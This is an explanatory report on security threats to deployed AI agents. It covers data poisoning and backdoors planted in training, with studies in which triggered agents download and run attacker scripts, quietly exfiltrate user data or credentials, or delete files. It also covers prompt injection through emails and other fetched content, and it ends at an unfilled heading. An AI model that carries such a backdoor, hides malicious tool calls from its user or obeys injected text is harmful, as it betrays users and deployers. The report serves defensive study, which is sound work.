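# Training-time and runtime security threats to deployed AI agents

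## What is a deployed AI agent, and when can it be attacked?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and uses the results to choose the next action. Given a goal, an agent may search files, run commands and send messages before it reports back, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. People use agents to write code, file expenses and handle correspondence. Much of that work involves reading outside material and then taking actions with real consequences.

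An attacker can act during training time or at runtime. Training time covers everything that shapes the model before its release. Runtime is when the finished model runs as an agent and acts on real inputs. Usually one organisation, the developer, trains the model, and another, the deployer, puts an agent built on it into use.

Much of the vocabulary for these attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited developers, deployers and security researchers to describe the threats they see. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats, and that the basic principles of computer security still apply but need adapting.

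An ordinary example of a deployed AI agent is an assistant that a company gives to its sales staff. It reads incoming email, searches a shared drive and can send email. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief, uses a very similar email agent to illustrate an attack.

### The parts of an agent

The model is a set of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. They determine how the model responds to text, and they normally stay the same while the agent works. If the assistant uses a customer's name from last week, another component has stored the name and added it to the model's input.

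The model's context contains everything it can take into account at one step: the standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and whatever those tools have returned so far. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles this text as a list of items. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, with system messages at the top, then developer, user and assistant messages. The model has to learn to follow this ranking, because all the items reach it as one sequence of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes.

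The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes it from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts, and from the platform through which a customer gets the agent. Under this definition, the company's mail server and shared drive are part of the environment, and the code that passes messages between them and the model is part of the harness. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* instead uses "harness" for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, and NIST's notice uses the term "scaffolding".

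A tool is a function the agent can call. The assistant has three tools, which read mail, search the drive and send mail. The model only produces a structured request to call a tool, and the harness executes it.

Plugins are third-party packages, skills or servers that add tools or instructions to an agent. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to outside data and software. According to Bolin, an MCP server can change the list of tools it offers in the middle of a conversation. Bolin also writes that the Codex sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

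Memory is whatever the harness stores and later puts back into the context, such as saved notes or summaries of old conversations. Liu also counts files of written procedures as memory. A deployer can edit these files to change how an agent behaves without retraining it, and so can an attacker who has the ability to edit them. Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in memory.

An agent's permissions determine which accounts and files it can use and which actions it can take. In Anthropic's products, a user can set an action to run always, only with approval, or never. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a calendar freely but have to ask before sending an invitation. Security engineers aim for least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task requires.

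How a deployer enforces a permission matters as much as what it permits. Suppose the company wants a human to approve every email sent outside the company. It can write that rule into the assistant's standing instructions, which the model will probably follow. This is a probabilistic control, a defence that works most of the time. Trained classifiers that look for attacks are also probabilistic controls. Alternatively, the company can write the rule into the code that runs the send tool. This is a deterministic control, because the code applies the rule in the same way whatever the model produces.

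### One turn of the loop

A sales manager asks the assistant to answer a customer who wrote in that morning and attach the current price list. The sequence below follows Bolin's description of the agent loop and adds Liu's permission check between the model's output and any outside action.

1. The harness assembles the context from the standing instructions, the descriptions of the three tools, any saved memory and the manager's request.
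2. The model reads the context and produces either a final reply or a tool call. Here it asks to read the customer's email.
3. The harness checks the request against the permissions and runs the tool.
4. The harness appends the result, the full text of the email, to the context and queries the model again.
5. The model asks for a search of the drive, then for the price list, then for the send tool, and each time the harness repeats the check and appends the result.
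6. The model produces a message with no tool call in it, the manager sees that the reply has gone out, and the turn ends.

A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. In Codex, each new prompt contains the entire previous one, so what the agent read early on is still in the context when it acts later. The harness replaces this text with a shorter representation of the conversation only when it approaches the context window, the most text a model can process at once. So when the sales assistant's model decides what to send and to whom, its context contains a stranger's email as well as the manager's request.

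### How developers train the model, and who controls each step

The developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which gives it broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of example answers that show the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as its example. Human raters compared pairs of InstructGPT's answers, and a separate reward model learned to predict their preferences. Its predictions were used as the scores.

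Developers now also score models on whole tasks in reinforcement learning environments, where the model attempts a job and software can check the outcome. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe these environments as central to training at the leading laboratories. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

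Developers have the least control over their training data during pretraining. OpenAI says in its public summary of training content for GPT-5.5 that the text came from public sources, partners, synthetic text and human writers. It totals more than 10 trillion tokens, which is too much for people to read. Vassilev and colleagues add that a dataset is often a list of links to other people's servers, so in most cases no single organisation controls all the data behind a model. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of adding to the training data.

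Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, and the developer selects what goes into them, though the example answers and preference ratings may come from large numbers of people. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets the tasks and the scoring, but if it buys an environment from a supplier, the supplier has written part of both.

Most deployers choose a model that has already been trained. Some fine-tune it on their own records, which adds another training step that they control. A company that builds on openly released weights also has to trust whoever published that copy, since a third party may have altered it.

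### Two stages and four capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks on generative AI by the stage they target. The main kind of training-time attack is data poisoning, in which an attacker puts chosen examples into the training data to change what the model learns. One possible aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Inference-time attacks target the finished model while it runs. For agents, the main one is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the text to the agent and indirect when the text arrives in content the agent fetches.

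The taxonomy then asks what the attacker is able to control, and gives four answers.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Stage | The sales assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or alter some of the training examples | Training time | Publish web pages that the developer's crawler will collect |
| Model control | Change the weights, through a fine-tuning service or an open release | Training time, for whoever deploys the altered model | Offer the company a doctored model to build on |
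| Resource control | Change documents or pages that the model will read | Runtime | Send the company an email |
| Query access | Submit inputs to the model directly | Runtime | Log in as a member of staff and type a request |

An attacker with query access is the user, and often wants the system to do something its owner forbids. With resource control, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. Gaining resource control over an agent that reads incoming mail takes almost no effort, because the attacker needs only the email address.

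*Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025) is an imperfect fit for agents. It describes security research on agents as still at an early stage and treats third-party plugins as one supply-chain dependency among several. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), a paper on defences for agents, assumes an attacker who cannot tamper with the weights or the harness, and identifies four remaining routes of attack: a hostile request from the user, hostile content from outside, a contaminated memory, and a compromised skill, plugin or tool. All four take effect at runtime, although the last two need some preparation.

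The word "poisoning" is ambiguous. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that it is applied to pretraining data, document collections, tool descriptions and memory. A defence for one of these may not protect another. Putting a false price list in the company's shared drive is a runtime attack, even if a research paper calls it poisoning, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

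### When the attacker acts and when the harm occurs

Training-time and runtime attacks both do their damage at runtime, because a model cannot leak a document or send an email unless it is running. The two kinds of attack differ in when the attacker acts.

The delay between an attacker's act and the harm can range from a minute to years. A hostile email may take effect within a minute of arriving. Web data can take much longer. Anthropic's (2026) public summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5 says that web data was collected from March 2024 to July 2026. If the crawler picked up a page in the first month, more than two years would have passed before collection ended. Attacks through memory and plugins fall in between, since an attacker may plant a note or publish a package weeks before any agent uses it.

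This affects how to read experiments. The memory tests in *Beyond Handcrafted Security* begin with the contaminated entry already in place and don't measure the planting, so their success rates don't reflect how hard the entry was to plant. This also affects investigations. A company that looks into a misdirected email will see the email in its logs, but the cause may be a note from the spring or a web page from before the company bought the assistant.

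### Attacks and mistakes

Agents also do harm without an attacker. For example, the assistant might send a confidential price list to the wrong Mr Schmidt. NIST's notice distinguishes such cases from attacks by listing three sources of risk: adversarial attacks at training or inference time, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and uncompromised models whose own behaviour is a threat, for instance because they meet a goal as literally stated but miss its purpose. Only the first two involve an adversary. Natanzi and Tang define an attack as an intentional action by an adversary, and a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or that can be triggered by accident. An unlimited right to send email is a vulnerability because an attacker could exploit it and the assistant could misuse it by mistake.

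Accidental errors and attacks share some remedies, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but they should be measured separately because an agent's average behaviour on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour under attack. An error that occurs once in ten thousand ordinary tasks may be tolerable, but an attacker who finds the input that causes it can trigger it every time.

People can also use agents to attack others, for example by breaking into their systems. This is a separate problem because the agent's operator is the attacker.

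### Five points of comparison

Either a poisoned web page or a hostile email could cause the sales assistant to forward a contract to a stranger. The two attacks differ on five points, which also distinguish the other attacks on agents from one another.

1. What must the attacker control? It may be a slice of the training data, the weights themselves, a plugin that the company has installed or just an email account. The harder this is to obtain, the fewer people can mount the attack.

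2. How often can they try? The sender of an email can send another tomorrow. An adaptive attacker, one who revises the attack after seeing how the defence responds, gains a great deal from this. Someone who plants text in a pretraining corpus may wait a year for a result, and may never learn whether the text got in. Repetition also changes the meaning of an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1% per attempt, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance.

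3. How many agents does one success affect? The email reaches one company's assistant. Altered weights go to every deployer who builds on them, and a compromised plugin to everyone who has installed it.

4. What persists afterwards? Text in the context goes when the conversation ends, unless the harness has saved some of it. An entry in memory stays until somebody deletes it. A change to the weights lasts as long as the model remains in use, and may survive into later models that a developer trains from it.

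5. Who can repair the damage? The company can delete an email, clear a memory, remove a plugin or withdraw a permission on the same afternoon. It usually cannot retrain the model. For that it depends on the developer, and until a corrected version arrives it can only switch to another model, restrict what the assistant is able to do, or turn it off.

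## What can an attacker plant in an agent before release?

An attacker who can influence a model's training can give it a false belief, a preference for a particular company's products, or a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates general changes in safety behaviour from backdoors, which stay dormant until a trigger appears. Backdoors are the greater worry for agents because a deployer would soon switch off an agent that misbehaved all the time.

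### How training binds a trigger to a behaviour

During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. Data poisoning uses this step. A poisoned example contains the trigger followed by the output the attacker wants, so each pass over it makes that output a little more likely after the trigger. The clean text in the dataset still teaches ordinary behaviour, but it rarely contains the trigger, so it does little to correct the association directly.

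*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's aim as two conditions. Let *f*(*x*; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ on input *x*. The original weights are θ₀ and the poisoned ones θ\*. The function τ adds the trigger to an input, and π turns the normal output *y* into the one the attacker wants.

- Without the trigger, *f*(*x*; θ\*) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀).
- With the trigger, *f*(τ(*x*); θ\*) = π(*y*).

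Ordinary testing checks only the first condition, because the tester doesn't know what τ adds.

In an agent, π(*y*) can be a tool call, which the harness runs with the agent's permissions, whereas a chatbot's π(*y*) is text that does no damage until somebody reads it and acts on it. Suppose a backdoored model powers the sales assistant, and a certain phrase in an incoming email makes it call the send tool with a contract attached. The call has the same form as a legitimate one, so the harness sends the contract unless a permission rule forbids it.

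*Watch Out for Your Agents*, a 2024 study summarised in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), distinguishes triggers in the user's query, in what the agent observes while it works, and in its own intermediate reasoning. An agent that reads files and web pages gives the attacker many more places to put a trigger.

### The 250-document result

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, often 0.1%. Large models would then be hard to poison because their datasets are so big. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their datasets grew.

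The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each model saw 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in training. They trained each of the 24 configurations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

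The planted behaviour was to output gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in several hundred random tokens. The team compared the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how improbable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded writing. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the backdoor failed at every size with 100.

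The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its corpus. For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the corpus, a share more than twenty times larger, but the attack worked about equally well on both models. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the corpus, attacking the largest model would have required 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of that length.

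The pattern held in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at the trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly released Meta model, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples still determined the attack's success when the clean fine-tuning data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

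The pretraining result is about a very simple behaviour, though. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a pretrained model without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a real model goes through next, and in the language-switching experiment, further clean training slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic, which took part in the research, wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing vulnerable code.

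### Can poisoned web text produce a malicious command?

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a behaviour that matters much more for agents. Their attacker can only add documents to the pretraining corpus, and wants the agent to respond to a trigger by running a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server. The model only has to learn one fixed command, but the attacker can change the script at any time.

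The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then post-trained each model into a command-line agent, using only clean data, in three steps: supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, training on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers to safety-related requests, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with checkable outcomes.

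The study compared two kinds of trigger. The first is a rare string that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The second is an ordinary string that occurs naturally on the intended victim's machine, in this case any file path containing "anthropic". The paths used in the test did not appear in the poisoned data. With an ordinary string, the attacker needs no access at runtime because the user's own request supplies the trigger.

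The table gives the success rates at the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts in which the agent produced the malicious command. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | Model size | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% |
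| Ordinary string | 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues lead with Pass@32, arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a recurring trigger, but 92.7% is easy to misread as the risk from a single request. When a user makes one request containing the trigger, the 4B agent has about an even chance of producing the malicious command.

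Repeated attempts also help the attacker less than they would if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed. In one of the 4B runs, the rare string worked in 3.96% of single attempts. If that rate applied to every prompt, 1 − (1 − 0.0396)³² = 73% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 20.0% did. The successes must therefore have clustered on certain prompts, while most of the others almost never produced the command.

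Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks rather than the two triggers. The prompts for the ordinary string were requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. The prompts for the rare string were unrelated jobs such as checking files or logs, and the team had removed anything that involved downloading or installing.

The backdoor was nearly invisible on clean prompts. The finished agents never produced the malicious command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. Models trained without poison never produced it. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The trigger-free checks used the rare-string tasks, so they are weaker evidence about how a poisoned agent would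 handle a setup request that mentions another company's path.

The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, while others stated the connection as a fact in ordinary technical prose. The figures in the table come from the prose documents. The imitation conversations reached only 3.2% with the ordinary string at 4B, and 0.0% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a learned pattern of response but not a learned belief, since nothing in the clean data contradicts the belief. Prose is also harder to filter out than text visibly formatted as a chat transcript.

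At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the corpus contained about 100 million poisoned tokens in roughly 500,000 short documents. The team also tried 250 poisoned documents, and the success rate was 0% in all five runs across the three model sizes. At about 200 tokens each, these documents totaled 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. The team then tried 2,500 documents, which contained slightly more poisoned tokens than the earlier study used, and four runs finished with Pass@32 rates between 0% and 1.4%.

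So the 250-document result does not carry over to this attack, at least in models of this size. It is hard to say where the threshold lies, because the strongest combination, the 4B model with the ordinary string, has no runs between 250 and about 500,000 documents. Results also vary widely between runs, with the three 1.7B runs using the ordinary string finishing between 24.4% and 83.5%.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

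Fine-tuning is a more direct route because the datasets are much smaller and can contain examples of an agent using its tools, which lets the attacker show the model the exact sequence of calls to imitate. Getting access to these datasets is the difficult part. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of poisoning web data.

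In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned a small number of the demonstrations used to train web-browsing and tool-using agents. The agents then leaked confidential user information more than 80% of the time when a trigger appeared. Four guardrail models (separate models that screen for harmful behaviour) and a defence that examines the agent's weights all failed to detect or prevent this behaviour. The study also covers poison that agents pick up from their surroundings while gathering training data, an attack that spans runtime and training.

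*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) gives the most detailed account of data theft. Zhang and Pei fine-tuned three open models of 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters to steal data in two steps. The agent first calls the tool that retrieves stored information about the user, then sends that information to the attacker's server inside what looks like a routine search request. It also answers the user's question.

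The triggers are combinations of one to five ordinary words from a particular field, such as the name of a dementia drug or the vocabulary of livestreaming. People who work in the field type these words anyway, so the attacker can choose a group of victims without contacting them. With 2,500 training examples per trigger, the agents made the two calls on 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered queries. On 5,000 general queries, one-word triggers misfired about 1% of the time and longer ones at most 0.3%. Scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%.

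These rates come from a sandbox with invented user data. Zhang and Pei also calculate that the agent could extract about 7.8 of 10 personal details over five turns, assuming the user keeps answering follow-up questions. The estimate drops to 0.8 if each turn has only a 25% chance of continuing the attack. The theft also depends on the agent being able to both read stored personal data and send requests to arbitrary servers. Many self-hosted agents can do both, but hosted services with a strict list of permitted destinations are less exposed.

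A trigger can also be a date. SilentCall, another 2026 attack that *Model-as-a-Trojan* describes, produces agents that behave correctly until the system clock reaches a chosen year. From then on, they add a credential-stealing tool call to the legitimate one in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mention it in the reply. Monitoring tool calls can catch the theft even when the model's text gives no sign of it.

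Writing poisoned training examples takes little human labour. In Li, Li and colleagues' *AutoBackdoor* (2025), an AI agent chose the triggers, wrote the examples, revised the clumsy ones and started the fine-tuning. Three open models trained with 200 poisoned examples, a fifth of the training set, recommended the attacker's chosen brand in about 94% to 96% of triggered cases. With 10 poisoned examples, they did so in 31% to 61% of cases. The planted behaviours were all text, such as biased recommendations and slanted peer reviews, so these results don't show how many examples an attacker would need to plant a malicious tool call.

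### Ready-made models with a backdoor

An attacker can avoid the problem of access by fine-tuning a model and publishing it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and offer it to others as, for example, a specialist coding assistant. The attacker then controls every fine-tuning example, and the victim installs the model voluntarily.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, backdoored an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The code causes harm only if a person or an agent uses it.

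Syros and colleagues had to do considerably more work to make a capable coding agent carry out the attack itself. They modified two open-weight models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, so that when a tool result contained a trigger, such as a file name in a directory listing, the agent would delete the user's working files, install a hook that leaked every later command, or open the machine to remote access.

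The first stage of the method implants the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of example: clean tasks, poisoned tasks, and copies of the poisoned tasks with the trigger and the malicious call removed. The copies teach the model to behave normally when a task resembles a poisoned one but lacks the trigger. Fine-tuning made the models worse at coding, so the second stage was a short period of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks.

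The attack required poisoning a large share of the training data. At the higher of two doses, one in four examples in the final training set was poisoned, and the agents carried out the attack in 84.1% to 94.8% of trials on unfamiliar software projects. At the lower dose, one in six, they did so in 32.7% to 63.4% of trials. On tasks like those used in training, even the lower dose led to the attack in at least 85.9% of trials, so testing only on familiar tasks would have overstated how well the attack works on unfamiliar projects.

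Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor. In the 4B model, the command-leaking attack's success rate rose from 94.8% before this training to 96.2% after it. The model's score on one benchmark of terminal tasks also rose, from 24.1% to 35.6%. That exceeded the original model's 31.0%, which would give people a reason to choose the compromised version. But the original model had not received the extra training, and the 9B model stayed below its starting point on both benchmarks when the score included timed-out tasks.

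When the poisoned examples left out written reasoning that acknowledged the trigger, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to between 0% and 1%. When the examples include that reasoning, the model mentions the trigger in its own reasoning, where a monitor could see it. Syros and colleagues also made a backdoor that fired only if the harness offered one particular tool. With that tool present, the attack worked in 62.8% of trials on the 4B model and 95.0% on the 9B model. It never worked without the tool or in a different harness. A deployer who tests a downloaded model in one harness and runs it in another could therefore miss such a backdoor.

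### Are larger models easier to poison?

The attacks on pretraining all used models far smaller than those leading companies sell, so it matters a great deal how attack success changes with model size. Souly and colleagues found no effect of size between 600 million and 13 billion parameters when the number of poisoned documents was fixed. Hu and colleagues found that success rose steeply between 600 million and 4 billion parameters, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable.

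In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite after clean fine-tuning. They planted a preference for one of two rival companies in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. The preference had no trigger, so clean chat training may have weakened it more easily than it would a rule triggered by one unusual string. Neither team tested both kinds of poison in the same models.

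Attacks on fine-tuning show no clearer trend with model size. The 9B model in *Kerkoporta* was not consistently easier to backdoor than the 4B one. In benchmark experiments for their survey, Li and colleagues found that attack success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. Some published attacks that edit the weights directly were much less effective on newer models. It is fair to conclude that size alone offers no protection. The stronger claim that the largest models are the most exposed rests on one study of three small model sizes.

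The experiments so far also don't settle whether planting a malicious command takes a fixed share of the training corpus or a fixed number of documents, as planting gibberish does. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens. If the command takes a fixed share of 0.1%, the attacker needs 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. If it takes a fixed number, half a million documents might be enough, however large the corpus grows.

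### Getting poison past the crawler and the filters

Putting a page on the web is easy, but getting its text into a training set is harder. Anthropic argues that the attacker's main limit has always been access to the training data, not the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned page was included could simply make that page longer.

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds that one realistic method, automated posting in the comment sections of other people's websites, would work. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated the later steps to avoid defacing real sites.

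1. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
2. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.
3. Of those, 5.5% were on pages that survived the filters for length, repetition, language and quality.

Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which around 6,500 would have a comment section. An automated campaign could do that. Half a million documents would take around 380 million pages and 13 million comments, which would be much harder. These figures understate the difficulty, because the sample contained only pages that the crawler had already collected, and the test comments averaged 37.5 words, much shorter than the documents in either poisoning study.

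Filtering removes most web pages before training, but it isn't designed to detect poison. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes a first round of processing that cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. The rules target very short pages, excessive symbols, repeated text and boilerplate, so a fluent paragraph containing a false claim doesn't break them. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, not far below the 7.2% for pages with their natural comments. When developers have a model rewrite web text before training, the rewriting removes the gibberish used in the attack that needs the fewest documents, but preserves about two-thirds of planted claims.

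Deliberately bad text has already reached at least one public training set. Some website owners use a program called Nepenthes to trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, the same public corpus that Hu and colleagues used, and found one such page. This matches the paper's estimate of about one, since the crawls it searched held 36 of these pages and its reconstruction of FineWeb's filters lets 3% of them through. A single page of nonsense is harmless, but it shows that a hostile publisher can get text into a training corpus.

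Commercial developers may well resist poisoning better than the public pipelines do. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from*, a report on a movement that hopes to spoil future models, notes that companies filter and review their data, which makes commercial systems considerably harder to poison. The companies publish too little about this screening for outsiders to measure it. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Hu and colleagues are less optimistic because an attack needs so few poisoned documents that a filter would have to catch almost all of them.

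### Has anyone done this to a deployed agent?

None of these studies documents a real attack in which a backdoor planted during training took control of a deployed agent. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack. Hu and colleagues built their own agents and used invented file paths. Zhang and Pei worked in a sandbox, and Syros and colleagues never released their compromised models. The maze page in FineWeb is real, but it was made to waste a crawler's time.

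The lack of known cases is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for a runtime attack. A company can find a hostile email in its logs, but an untriggered backdoor leaves no such evidence. Later fine-tuning may also have weakened or erased some backdoors before anyone noticed them, although *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that others persist or take a new form.

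For a company choosing a model today, the most plausible of these threats is a ready-made model that an unknown publisher has tampered with. This attack has worked in current open-weight models, it doesn't depend on crawlers collecting the attacker's text or filters missing it, and the attacker can test it before anyone downloads the file. Poisoning a leading developer's pretraining data could reach far more agents, but the attacker would have to get a large amount of text through a process they can't observe, then wait for the model's release.

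## How can text that an agent reads take control of it?

An attacker with no influence over a model's training can still send an email to a company that uses the model. If the company's agent reads the email and follows instructions in it, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection without changing the model's weights. This is possible because of the way a language model receives its input.

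### One stream of tokens

The harness passes the model its whole context as one sequence of tokens, t₁ to tₙ, and the probability of each possible next token, P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ), depends on the whole sequence. When the sales assistant answers its mail, that sequence contains both the manager's request and a stranger's email. The same weights process both, and either can make the model more likely to call the send tool.

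The markers that give each item its role are part of the same sequence. The harness can use reserved tokens that ordinary text never produces to stop outsiders from forging these markers, but no code guarantees that the model will treat text according to the marker before it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

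Markers also can't show which sentences the agent should act on. An email asking the company to send a revised contract to a new address may be a normal request from the customer or an identically worded attempt by someone else to steal the contract.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with an instruction for AI agents to treat the quoted attacks as educational and not to follow them. This instruction is most useful for an agent that follows instructions it reads on web pages, which is the weakness the study describes.

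### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a website asks for a visitor's name and pastes whatever they type into a line of SQL. A visitor can type SQL syntax that ends the name early and adds a command, which the database then runs.

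Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database works out the query's structure without the name, so nothing the visitor types can become a command, even in an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

In prompt injection, a model treats data as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. This can happen because a model doesn't fix the structure of its instructions before it reads the data. Developers can train the model to give some text priority, mark the data as data or try to detect attacks. David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. Blocking known attack phrases is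 especially weak, because an attacker can always reword them.

Another difference is that an agent has to let the content of an email affect what it does, whereas a database never has to act on a customer's name. If the sales assistant ignored every request in a customer's message, it could not send the price list the customer asked for. Completely separating instructions from data would therefore make the agent much less useful.

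David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Engineers who expect such a fix may build systems that are unsafe without it. Gavish (2026), who works at a company that sells an email assistant, takes a similar view in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that prompt injection is not the kind of problem one solves and then moves on from. Both judgements concern current language models, and neither proves that a different design would have the same weakness.

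### Who attacks and who is harmed

Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break the safety rules its developer trained into it. The two attacks are easiest to tell apart by who wrote the hostile text and who is harmed if it works.

| Attack | Who supplies the text | What the attacker wants to override | Who usually suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The developer's safety rules | People outside the conversation, such as the targets of a scam the model helps to write |
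| Direct injection | The user | The deployer's instructions | The deployer |
| Indirect injection | An outsider, through content the agent fetches | The user's request | The user or the deployer |

Sources use the term "jailbreaking" differently. Akamai's *Indirect Prompt Injection*, a security vendor's guide, treats it as the same thing as direct injection. Unit 42 uses "jailbreak methods" for the wording and encoding tricks that help an indirect injection get past a model's safeguards, so one attack can involve both jailbreaking and indirect injection. The attacker's identity still matters for defence, because a company can log what its staff type and suspend an account, but neither measure stops an outsider who sends the text in an email.

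### An indirect injection, step by step

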